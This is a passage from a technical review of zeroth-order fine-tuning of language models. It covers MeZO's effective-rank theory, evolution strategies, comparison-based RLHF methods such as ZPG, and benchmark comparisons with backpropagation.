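A perturbation method needs only two forward passes per update, but each update is so noisy that training might take too many updates to be practical. In the standard analysis of zeroth-order optimization, the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of parameters $d$, which would rule these methods out for a model with billions of parameters.

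### The classical slowdown

The argument rests on a standard inequality, the descent lemma. Let $\ell$ be the sharpest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the optimizer takes a step with learning rate $\eta$ along an estimate $\hat g$ that averages to the true gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{t+1})] - L(\theta_t) \;\le\; -\eta\,\|\nabla L\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, \ell\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2$$

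The first term is the decrease in the loss from moving downhill, and the second is the largest increase that curvature can cause. With the exact gradient, the best learning rate is $1/\ell$, and the loss falls by at least $\|\nabla L\|^2/2\ell$. The squared length of the SPSA estimate is $d$ times that of the gradient, so the best learning rate and the guaranteed fall in the loss are both $d$ times smaller.

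Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model with Adam in 625 steps. At the predicted slowdown of 13 billion, MeZO would have needed about 8 trillion steps. It took 20,000, so the prediction is too high by a factor of about 400 million, though the comparison is rough because Adam is not plain gradient descent.

Classical lower bounds also point to a slowdown proportional to $d$. They show that no zeroth-order method can do better in the worst case, but the loss of a particular model may be much easier to optimize.

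### The effective-rank argument

The descent lemma treats the loss as if it curved as sharply in every direction as it does in the sharpest one. Nearly all of an SPSA step is orthogonal to the gradient, and if the loss is almost flat in those orthogonal directions, moving along them raises it very little.

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, makes this precise. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. For a random direction $z$, the curvature term $z^\top H z$ averages to the trace of $H$, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The descent lemma puts $d\ell$ in its place, as though all $d$ eigenvalues were as large as the largest. The ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue is the effective rank:

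$$r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{\|H\|_{\mathrm{op}}}$$

Malladi and colleagues assume that $r$ is small near the current parameters. More exactly, they assume that some matrix with effective rank at most $r$, and no eigenvalue above $\ell$, bounds the curvature from above everywhere within a distance $\eta d G$, where $G$ is the largest gradient length for any single training example. That distance is enough to cover the longest step SPSA could take. They then prove that

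$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{t+1})] - L(\theta_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big[-\eta\,\|\nabla L\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\,\ell\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_{\mathcal B}\|^2\Big], \qquad \gamma \propto \frac{r}{n}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), $\nabla L_{\mathcal B}$ is the gradient on one batch, and $n$ is the number of random directions per step. The bracket is the guarantee for SGD, and the zeroth-order method achieves $1/\gamma$ of it by using a learning rate $\gamma$ times smaller. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. A second result puts the total number of steps for the whole run at about $r/n + 1$ times that of SGD. It needs stronger assumptions, chiefly that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum.

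The effective rank $r$ can be large even when the loss has high curvature in only a few directions. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, and the loss has curvature 1 in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. Then $r$ is 100. If the other directions instead have a curvature of 0.001, they add about a million to the trace, and $r$ is about a million. Malladi and colleagues write that the number of unusually large eigenvalues is an upper bound on the effective rank, but this holds only if the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero.

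Measuring $r$ for a large model takes too much computation, so they relied on indirect evidence. Earlier studies of networks trained with SGD found that most Hessian eigenvalues are near zero, with a few outliers. In their own experiments, MeZO trained about as fast on all the weights as on LoRA matrices or prefixes, which have far fewer parameters. If the slowdown were proportional to $d$, full fine-tuning would have been much slower.

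The argument assumes that the model has, in effect, already trained on the fine-tuning objective, and prompts help to meet this assumption by making the task resemble pre-training. A prompt here is a template that turns a task into text to continue, for example by adding "It was" to a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". In preliminary tests by Malladi and colleagues, MeZO worked only with prompts. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), by contrast, pre-training itself needed large populations, so the paper judges two-point methods unsuitable for it. The favourable theory therefore applies to models that backpropagation has already pre-trained, which include every language model fine-tuned in this section's studies.

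### Evidence about curvature

An older line of work supports the idea that fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) restricted updates to a low-dimensional space and found that this could work as well as tuning all the parameters. Malladi and colleagues cite fewer than 200 dimensions as enough. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by updating 13 parameters. These results show that good solutions can be reached within small subspaces, but not that moving in all the other directions is harmless, as the effective-rank argument requires.

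Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tried to test the idea with evolution strategies. They hypothesize that a few sharply curved directions govern improvement, and that their number does not grow in proportion to the model. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, made batches of 240 randomly perturbed copies of each, and scored every copy on 320 questions from each of three benchmarks. They then calculated how much the best of $N$ copies would improve on the original. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies, and larger models did not need more. The share of copies that beat the original depended heavily on the perturbation size, $\epsilon$. For the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 43% at $\epsilon = 0.0003$, 11% at 0.001 and zero at 0.003.

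This is evidence against the view that improving directions are too rare to find, but the classical theory never depended on that view. On a smooth loss, about half of all small enough perturbations improve the loss, however many parameters there are, but each improves it very little. The levelling-off is also weak evidence, as Liang and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the expected best of $N$ draws flattens as $N$ grows for almost any distribution. If the changes in score were normally distributed around zero, the expected best of 30 would be 91% of the expected best of 50.

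Their most direct evidence is an estimate of the Hessian's eigenvalues, based on a smoothed version of the accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions. Larger models had more concentrated curvature. They did not measure full Hessian spectra, and they ran this analysis on only one benchmark.

Liang and colleagues also found that nearly flat directions can do harm in the long run. With fixed settings, the training reward in both ES and GRPO runs rose, peaked and then fell. They explain this with a simple quadratic model that has a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones. Movement along the steep directions improves the reward quickly, but the effect of random movement along the nearly flat ones builds up slowly until it outweighs those gains. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, larger populations delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it.

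### Why about 30 perturbations can be enough

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that plain ES should not work on language models at all, because every random direction is almost perpendicular to the useful one unless the population grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The paper concludes that direct ES is "ineffective and unstable" and proposes searching a small space built from descent directions instead. The geometry is right, but whether ES works also depends on how much damage the perpendicular part of the step does.

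Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out both parts for the z-scored ES update. With step size $\alpha$ and population $N$, the part of the update that lies along the gradient averages at most $\alpha$, while the perpendicular part has length $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$. For 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, the perpendicular part is about 15,000 times longer, and it accumulates over a run like a random walk. In a quadratic landscape, the expected change in reward from one update is approximately

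$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R] \approx \frac{\alpha\,\|g\|^2}{\sqrt{\|g\|^2 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^2) + \frac{s^2}{\epsilon^2}}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward, $Q$ is the matrix of downward curvature, and $s$ is the size of the fine-grained jumps in the reward, which act like measurement noise. The population size $N$ appears only in the penalty on the right. Once $N$ is large enough to make the penalty small, adding more models gains almost nothing. The penalty depends on the trace of $Q$, as in the argument of Malladi and colleagues, not directly on $d$.

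The formula also shows why the perturbation size $\epsilon$ must be neither too small nor too large. If $\epsilon$ is too small, jumps in the reward mask the differences between good and bad directions, and if it is too large, curvature masks them.

Dailey and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen 2.5 7B with small Sudoku puzzles. They took checkpoints from a training run, computed 30 independent updates at each of several population sizes, and measured the gain from each update. The average gain rose with population size up to about 30 and then levelled off, while the updates kept getting shorter.

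They also found that for much of the training, all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the original, yet the updates still improved it. This effect was strongest when every update used the same 800 problems, and weaker with small batches. The relative scores still showed which directions were less bad, and averaging 30 of them cancelled much of the perpendicular movement. Smaller perturbations produced more models that beat the original, but training made much less progress. Liang and colleagues explain that ES succeeds because some perturbed models land in better regions. That may describe the start of training, when many perturbations do help, but it cannot describe the later stage.

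Cho and Han give another reason why population sizes differ so much between studies. A coarser reward produces more ties between perturbed models, so it takes a larger population to get a usable signal. MeZO works with a single pair of perturbations on the usual next-token loss, whereas ES with right-or-wrong rewards often seems to need about 30. The DPO loss changes smoothly with the parameters, so by this reasoning it should need few perturbations per step.

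The main gap for preference training is that these measurements come from supervised tasks and from puzzles or exam questions with checkable answers. They don't show whether the DPO loss or a reward model's score has the same kind of curvature. ComPO, a comparison-based method for preference pairs, instead assumes that the gradient is sparse.

### Learning from error-free rankings

The results above assume that the optimizer can read off the value of the objective, whereas a human comparison gives only an order. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, showed that the order can be enough, provided it is always right. In the simplest case, their method perturbs the parameters in two random directions, $z_1$ and $z_2$, asks which result is worse, and forms

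$$\hat g = \mathrm{sign}\big(f(\theta + \epsilon z_1) - f(\theta + \epsilon z_2)\big)\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

where $f$ is the quantity to minimise. A step against $\hat g$ moves away from the worse option and towards the better one. For small enough $\epsilon$, this lowers $f$ on average.

With more than two options, the method breaks the ranking into pairwise comparisons and averages over them. For example, a judge who ranks the best three of five options provides nine comparisons. Asking for a fuller ranking can help more than adding options. In tests on simple functions of 100 variables, ranking all 10 options in a set worked better than picking the best of 100.

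After $T$ rankings, the smallest gradient length reached during the run is at most of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, a model with a billion parameters would need a billion rankings for this bound to fall to 1.

On simulated robots, rankings of five attempts at a time worked about as well as the exact scores. Tang and colleagues also improved images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by ranking the results themselves. They adjusted only the random input from which each image starts, not the network's weights, so this was not fine-tuning. The method also worked in some experiments with wrong rankings, but the theory does not cover such errors. Tang and colleagues note that, in practice, the perturbation has to be large enough for a person to notice the difference.

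The assumption of error-free rankings fits RLHF poorly. The optimizer needs a ranking of policies by their average quality over all prompts and responses, but a judge sees single responses, and a worse policy will sometimes produce the better response. Judges also disagree about which response is better.

### Learning from noisy comparisons

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, allow for both problems. Their method, ZPG, has no reward model. Let $V(\theta)$ be the average reward of the responses that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces. One update goes as follows:

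1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and perturb the policy to $\theta + \epsilon v$.
2. Generate $N$ pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from the current policy and one from the perturbed policy.
3. Show each pair to $M$ judges and record the share $p$ who prefer the perturbed policy's response. Keep $p$ slightly away from 0 and 1.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap by inverting the preference model. For Bradley-Terry, the gap is $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
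5. Average the gaps over the $N$ pairs to estimate $V(\theta + \epsilon v) - V(\theta)$.
6. Form the gradient estimate and take a step along it to raise $V$:

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sigma^{-1}(p_n)\right) v$$

If 730 of 1,000 judges prefer the perturbed policy's response, the estimated gap is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. With 1,000 judges, the measured fraction $p$ typically has a random error of about 0.014, which changes the gap by about 0.07. The factor $d/\epsilon$ then multiplies this error by 1,000 when $d = 100$ parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

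Averaging over more pairs reduces the random part of the error, but a bias remains. Because $\sigma^{-1}$ is nonlinear, errors in $p$ do not cancel out after the conversion, even if $p$ is right on average. Only more judges per pair can reduce this bias. A smaller $\epsilon$ magnifies the bias, so $\epsilon$ cannot be as small as in ordinary zeroth-order methods.

The block-coordinate version, ZBCPG, differs only in the perturbation. It picks $K$ of the $d$ parameters at random and shifts each up or down by $\epsilon/\sqrt K$. This takes less computation and lets several machines test different blocks of parameters at once. In the GridWorld test described below, splitting the work this way sped up learning but produced a worse final policy, because each block had fewer judges.

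Zhang and Ying prove the same rate for both methods. For a policy picked at random from the run,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{Hd}{T} + d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + Hd\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of updates, $d$ the number of policy parameters, $M$ the number of judgments per pair and $N$ the number of response pairs per update. $H$ is the number of decisions in one episode, and rewards lie between 0 and $H$. $H$ is 1 if a whole response counts as one decision. The table gives the values that bring each term below 1 for a tiny policy with 1,000 parameters and $H = 1$, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

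| Term | Source of the error | Needed for $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Hd/T$ | Too few updates | $T > 10^3$ |
| $d^2\sqrt{(\log M)/M}$ | Too few judgments per pair | $M > 10^{12}$ |
| $Hd\sqrt{d/N}$ | Too few response pairs per update | $N > 10^9$ |

Together these come to $10^{24}$ judgments, or $d^8$, the growth rate that Zhang and Ying state for the total. For LoRA matrices with a million parameters, the requirement for $M$ alone would be $10^{24}$. If each policy's value were known exactly, only the $Hd/T$ term would remain, which is comparable to the square of the $\sqrt{d/T}$ that Tang and colleagues obtained. The other two terms arise because the judgments are noisy and because policies are judged by samples of their output.

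### How far the bounds can be trusted

The rate is an upper bound, so the true error may be far smaller, and ZPG may need far fewer than $10^{12}$ judgments per pair. In Zhang and Ying's own experiment, an agent learned well even though the bound was too large to guarantee anything useful. The agent made 20 moves on a simulated grid of 25 squares, some with rewards or penalties. Its policy had 100 parameters, and $T$, $N$ and $M$ were all 1,000. With these values, the judgment term of the bound is about 316 and the response-pair term about 632.

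ZPG reached an average return of 1.94 and ZBCPG 1.91. PPO with a learned reward model reached 1.80, an online version of DPO 1.71 and ordinary DPO −4.13, each with a margin of 0.09. ZPG and ZBCPG used no backpropagation at any stage, while the baselines trained with gradients. The lead over PPO is small enough that the margins overlap. The lead over DPO does not carry over to language models, because the agent's moves in this test went in the opposite direction 40% of the time, and the DPO formula does not hold in such a random environment. Text generation lacks this randomness, since the token a language model picks is always the one added to the text.

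With far fewer judges and a different preference model, both methods still finished ahead of the baselines, but their returns fluctuated more during training. Zhang and Ying suspect that this was partly because there was no KL penalty.

An upper bound can show that a method converges under certain conditions, but showing that a method will fail requires a lower bound for the kind of loss that language models actually have. The classical lower bounds cover only worst cases. The result of Malladi and colleagues is also an upper bound, and since nobody knows $r$ for their models, it does not predict how many steps a given run will take. A method can also converge to a poor model. Zhang and Ying's guarantee concerns only the size of the gradient, which is also small at a poor local optimum. When the objective is a reward model's score, the gradient can be small for a policy that exploits the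 reward model's flaws.

*Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (Galatolo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) dismisses Zhang and Ying's methods as "impractical in real-world scenarios" because of "extreme convergence issues". The grid experiment supports the claim that they are impractical, though not necessarily the claim about convergence. Training 100 parameters took a billion judgments, all supplied by a formula. Zhang and Ying list the number of human queries as a limitation and suggest using AI judges instead. AI judgments would be much cheaper, but they would bring back a learned substitute for human preferences, which Zhang and Ying dropped the reward model to avoid.

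## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning

The theory does not predict how many steps a real run takes, so the case for zeroth-order fine-tuning depends on experiments. Many of these use supervised tasks, in which every example has a known right answer. They show how well a zeroth-order optimizer can fit a language model to a clear goal and what resources it needs, but not whether preference training works without a backward pass. All the language models below were pre-trained with backpropagation, but except where noted, their zeroth-order fine-tuning did not use it.

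### MeZO's first results

Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, and on OPT, a family of text-generating models. On RoBERTa-large, they ran MeZO for 100,000 steps and Adam for 1,000. With 512 training examples per class, MeZO came within about 5 points of Adam on six classification tasks. The gap is wider with less data. When Cai and colleagues later ran a test with 16 examples per class, MeZO averaged 64.8% and first-order tuning averaged 73.0%.

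The main results come from the OPT-13B runs mentioned earlier, which used 20,000 steps for MeZO and 625 for Adam. Scores are out of 100, and those for SQuAD and DROP are F1 scores.

| Task | What the model has to do | Before tuning | MeZO | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Say whether a film review is positive | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| RTE | Say whether one text implies another | 59.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
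| CB | Say whether a text implies a claim, contradicts it or neither | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 59.0 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 38.5 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| WIC | Say whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| MultiRC | Judge proposed answers to a question about a passage | 46.9 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
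| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| ReCoRD | Pick the name missing from a sentence about a news story | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| SQuAD | Write a short answer found in a passage | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| DROP | Write a short answer that needs counting or arithmetic | 14.6 | 31.4 | 31.3 |

MeZO scored higher than Adam or within 1 point of it on seven of the eleven tasks, but this somewhat overstates how close the two methods are. The MeZO column shows the best score for each task from three versions, one tuning all the weights, one LoRA matrices and one a prefix. The version that tuned all the weights beat Adam or came within 1 point of it on only six tasks. On COPA and ReCoRD, Adam left the model worse than before tuning, and MeZO hardly changed the ReCoRD score. Over the other nine tasks, MeZO's average is 3.8 points below Adam's, and on CB the gap is 14 points.

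At 30 and 66 billion parameters, there was no Adam run to compare with. MeZO improved the 30-billion-parameter model on all six tasks tested and the 66-billion-parameter model on five. The larger model's score on the sixth task, RTE, fell from 67.2 to 66.4.

On the 30-billion-parameter model, each MeZO step was 7.74 times as fast as an Adam step and used one GPU instead of eight. With 32 times as many steps, MeZO took about four times as long overall but used about half as many GPU-hours. Malladi and colleagues warn that the time savings depend heavily on the implementation. When Cai and colleagues timed a 1.3-billion-parameter model on SST-2, processing one text at a time, a MeZO step took 0.21 seconds and an Adam step took 0.12.

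### Prompts and direct optimization of accuracy

Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO with and without prompts on RoBERTa-large, using a small budget of 10,000 forward passes. Without a prompt, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 51.9% on SST-2, from 65.1% to 34.8% on SNLI, and from 66.7% to 19.5% on TREC. These tasks have two, three and six classes, so the scores without a prompt were close to chance. The need for a prompt is probably a mild restriction for preference training, which usually starts from a model that already writes responses to prompts.

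The experiment closest to training on a reward optimized accuracy or F1 directly instead of the next-token loss. It used RoBERTa-large for classification and OPT-13B for SQuAD.

| What MeZO optimized | SST-2 | SST-5 | SNLI | TREC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before tuning) | 79.0 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 32.0 | 46.2 |
| Next-token loss | 93.3 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 94.3 | 84.7 |
| Accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD | 92.7 | 48.9 | 82.7 | 68.6 | 78.5 |

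Direct optimization worked, but it always gave a lower score than training on the next-token loss, even on the measure being optimized. A likely reason is that a coarse objective produces more ties between perturbed models. The gap ranges from 0.3 points on SNLI to 26 on TREC, so it is hard to predict how much a coarse objective will lower the score on a new task.

A stricter test comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's answer is right. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) adapted MeZO to this and got a final accuracy of zero in some settings. In two of these settings, all three runs started with accuracy above zero, so training made the model worse. The paper suggests noisy updates, weak differences between rewards and sensitivity to the learning rate as possible causes, but does not test them separately.

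How well these results carry over to preference tuning depends on the objective. The DPO loss resembles the classification loss, since it compares fixed options and changes smoothly with the parameters. But the options in SST-2 are single words such as "great" and "terrible", while a preference pair contains two whole responses, and the DPO margin adds up changes in log-probability over every token in them. A reward model's score is more like the F1 objective, because the language model has to generate an answer before it can be scored. But SQuAD answers are only a few words long, and each question has a right answer. None of these experiments measured the KL divergence or checked for reward hacking. High accuracy on a labelled test set does not show what an optimizer would do with a reward that only approximates what people want.

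### Attempts to improve MeZO

MeZO's updates are noisy because both the direction and the batch are random. Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, reduced the noise from the batch. Every few steps, their optimizer, MeZO-SVRG, saves a copy $\bar\theta$ of the parameters and estimates the gradient there on the whole training set. Between these points, it updates the model with

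$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big[\hat g_{\mathcal B}(\theta) - \hat g_{\mathcal B}(\bar\theta) + \hat g_{\mathrm{full}}(\bar\theta)\big]$$

The first two terms use the same batch $\mathcal B$, so much of the error from an unusual batch cancels. The last term still comes from a single random direction, so the noise from that choice of direction remains.

With the same number of forward passes, MeZO-SVRG reached up to 20% higher accuracy than MeZO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it often passed MeZO's best accuracy in half the GPU-hours. It stores three times as many values as the model has parameters. Gautam and colleagues ran most of their tests without prompts, where MeZO is weakest, so the gain over a well-prompted MeZO may be smaller. When Panchal and colleagues tried this kind of variance reduction on Llama 3.1 8B, it added 11.1 points on AGNews, a news-topic classification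 task, but lost 4.2 points on GSM8K math problems.

Other methods perturb fewer dimensions. Sparse methods perturb only some of the weights, while low-rank methods build the perturbation of each weight matrix from a much smaller random matrix. Tong and Chen (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces*, set the perturbation to $U Z V^\top$, where $Z$ is a random 36-by-36 matrix. A 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix then needs 1,296 random numbers instead of about 4 million. Earlier low-rank methods chose $U$ and $V$ at random, but their method, AdaSub-ZO, learns them from differences in the loss. They compared it with other methods on OPT-1.3B, and the averages below cover seven tasks, all with prompts.

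| Method | Main change from MeZO | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Uses backpropagation | 72.0 |
| AdaSub-ZO | Learned low-rank perturbations and momentum | 69.1 |
| SubZero | Random low-rank perturbations | 68.3 |
| S-MeZO | Perturbs only some weights | 67.7 |
| MeZO | None | 67.6 |
| LOZO | Random low-rank perturbations | 67.6 |
| ZO-AdaMU | Adam-style averages | 67.5 |

Three years of work on MeZO closed about a third of the gap between it and backpropagation on these tasks. The learned subspace accounts for little of that improvement, since AdaSub-ZO scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on each task with $U$ and $V$ fixed.

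The sparse method gained almost nothing here. In tests by Panchal and colleagues, updating only the top 1% of the trainable parameters lowered accuracy on AGNews from 73.6% to 64.5%, perhaps because noise in the early steps led to a poor choice of parameters. Their paper also cites earlier work in which updating 0.1% of the weights, chosen for their sensitivity, matched full zeroth-order tuning and ran up to 2.5 times as fast. Sparsity may therefore be more useful for speed than for accuracy.

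*GRZO* tests a different direction for each example in the batch. It reports 81.6% on RTE with nearly the same memory use as inference, but its steps are 23% slower than MeZO's. It outperformed MeZO's sparse, low-rank and quantized variants on most tasks.

### Adding some backpropagation

The largest gains came from a method that brings backpropagation back. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Addax*, noticed that long texts account for most of the memory that backpropagation needs. Addax therefore computes ordinary gradients on short texts and zeroth-order estimates on long ones, and moves the parameters along a weighted sum:

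$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big[\alpha\, \hat g_{\mathrm{long}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\mathrm{short}}\big]$$

On OPT-13B, Addax scored 14% higher than MeZO on average and ran 15 times as fast, with similar memory use. It also outperformed Adam on seven of nine tasks. On OPT-30B, it scored over 16% higher than MeZO and ran 30 times as fast.

Li and colleagues believe that the zeroth-order estimate helps regularize training, since adding it improved accuracy even where memory was not a constraint. Their convergence theorem does not explain this improvement. For a model with $d$ parameters, a zeroth-order batch of $K^0$ texts and a first-order batch of $K^1$, the theorem gives the best weight for the zeroth-order estimate as $\alpha = K^0/(K^0 + dK^1)$. With equal batches and 13 billion parameters, that weight is less than one ten-billionth, which in theory means ignoring the zeroth-order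 estimate almost completely.

Addax needs hardware that can run a backward pass. Splitting the data by length could also have a side effect on preference data, because judges often favour longer answers. Long responses would get noisy gradient estimates while short ones got accurate gradients, so the model would not learn equally well from both. Experiments would need to check whether this changes what the model learns about length.

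### Adam-style scaling

Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which helps when some parameters have much larger gradients than others. Cai and colleagues applied this scaling to MeZO without storing Adam's averages. On SST-2, their method, AdaMeZO, reached MeZO's final loss with about 70% fewer forward passes on each of three models. Each step took about 1.5 times as long, so it saved about 55% of the time.

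AdaMeZO's accuracy also improved, though it stayed well below that of first-order tuning. The results below are averages over the same eleven tasks as in the OPT-13B experiment.

| Model | Before tuning | MeZO | MeZO with adjusted learning rate | AdaMeZO | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47.4 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA-3B | 51.6 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 70.3 |

A better learning rate alone provided roughly half of the gain on OPT-1.3B and 40% of it on LLaMA-3B. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, argue that tuning can remove the advantage of Adam-style methods altogether. For a single random direction and a small $\epsilon$, the expected square of entry $i$ of the SPSA estimate is

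$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g_i^2\big] \approx \|\nabla L\|^2 + 2\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The first term is the same for every parameter, and in a large model it is far bigger than the second. Adam's scaling factors are therefore nearly equal for all parameters, and dividing by them only changes the overall learning rate.

Experiments by Dbouk and colleagues support this. They trained LoRA matrices on Llama 3.2 1B and on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. On the Llama model, plain zeroth-order descent scored 88.0% on SST-2 and an Adam version scored 88.9%, with a spread between runs of up to about 1 point. Both scored 76.2 on SQuAD. On XSum, where the model writes a one-sentence summary of a news article, they scored 22.0 and 22.4 on a measure of word overlap, up from 13.6 before tuning.

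The Adam version tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but a single running average for the whole model gave the same benefit with almost no extra memory. Dbouk and colleagues did not test AdaMeZO itself, so its momentum may still help. However, there is little reason to expect much from scaling each parameter separately.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. Malladi and colleagues estimated the size of each layer's gradient from forward passes and used it to rescale MeZO's perturbations and updates. Accuracy on TREC fell from 66.7% to 32.6%.

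### Comparison with memory-saving backpropagation

Most of these studies compare the memory use of their methods with that of ordinary backpropagation. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues objected in *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation* (2025) that this comparison leaves out activation checkpointing. The 2026 version of their study compares 16 ways of computing gradients, with three runs each. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and LoRA matrices of rank 1, the lowest possible. The figures for memory, steps and computation are for AGNews.

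| | Checkpointed backpropagation | Zeroth-order | Forward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews accuracy (23.5% before tuning) | 94.2% | 73.6% | 80.5% |
| BoolQ accuracy (51.6% before) | 88.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy (27.3% before) | 54.3% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Peak memory | 11.66 GB | 5.99 GB | 12.21 GB |
| Time per step, relative to backpropagation | 1 | 0.65 | 1.16 |
| Steps until convergence | 1,500 | 8,700 | 4,800 |
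| Total computation, in millions of teraFLOPs | 0.65 | 2.51 | 2.07 |

The zeroth-order method used about half the memory and took less time per step, but it needed nearly four times as much computation and ended with much lower accuracy. Averaging ten directions per step raised its AGNews accuracy to 86.7%, but required 37 times the total computation of checkpointed backpropagation.

The difference in running time is less clear. Multiplying the number of steps by the time per step suggests that the zeroth-order method takes about 3.8 times as long. Panchal and colleagues report a much smaller difference, with backpropagation converging 21 to 35% faster than the alternatives. That range is hard to reconcile with their other figures.

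The accuracy gaps are also much larger than in other studies. On BoolQ, MeZO with prompts reached 58.2% in this study, whereas Malladi and colleagues raised OPT-13B from 59.0% to 73.8% by tuning LoRA matrices with MeZO. The models, LoRA rank and number of steps all differ, and it is unclear which difference explains the gap. Panchal and colleagues also write that MeZO does not apply to text generation, though Malladi and colleagues had used it on SQuAD and DROP. Backpropagation's lead in accuracy is consistent with the averages in the other comparisons, but the size of that lead may be atypical in this study.

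Like checkpointing, in-place SGD saves memory. It updates each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then discards the gradient. Li and colleagues tested it on a single 40 GB GPU, where it could tune OPT-13B on six of nine tasks and ran out of memory on the other three. MeZO allowed larger batches. With 30 GB of memory and texts of 300 tokens, it could process 18 texts at once, compared with 2 for in-place SGD. Zeroth-order methods could therefore save more memory on preference pairs than on short classification tasks, because DPO needs the activations for two responses per example, and these are often long.

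### Forward gradients and Forward-Forward

*Gradients without Backpropagation* trained several kinds of network with forward gradients alone, but Malladi and colleagues say this line of work has had limited empirical success. Panchal and colleagues tested forward gradients on language models with up to 13 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter model that also processes images, forward gradients scored 1.1 to 6.9 points higher than the basic zeroth-order method on every task. Panchal and colleagues attribute the gain to forward gradients using the exact slope. Averaging forward gradients over many batches before each update raised BoolQ accuracy from 60.7% to 70.3%, still 18 points below backpropagation.

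In this setting, forward gradients had lower accuracy and saved neither memory nor time per step. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) likewise states that forward gradients give better estimates than perturbation methods but need more memory. It adds that a naive implementation may save no memory.

Better software would not solve the problem. Panchal and colleagues' own implementation cut the time per step from 5.54 to 3.99 milliseconds on a small network with 25,348 parameters, but forward gradients still took 9 times as long to converge as backpropagation and ended with a far larger error. An earlier method called SPRY reduces the noise by dividing the trainable parameters among many devices, so that each random direction covers fewer of them. According to Panchal and colleagues, SPRY converged up to 20 times as fast as earlier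 forward-gradient training and reached up to 13% higher accuracy than zeroth-order methods.

Forward gradients can also become unstable with Adam-style optimizers. On GSM8K, the measured slopes stayed between −50 and 50 with plain gradient descent but grew 8 to 10 times as large with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Large slopes cause large updates, which increase the weights and make the next slopes even larger. Some runs ended in numerical errors. Preference training normally uses optimizers of this kind, so it could have the same problem, but all of these tests used supervised tasks.

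The Forward-Forward results quoted earlier, for small images, are further still from preference training.

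## Experiments on preference pairs

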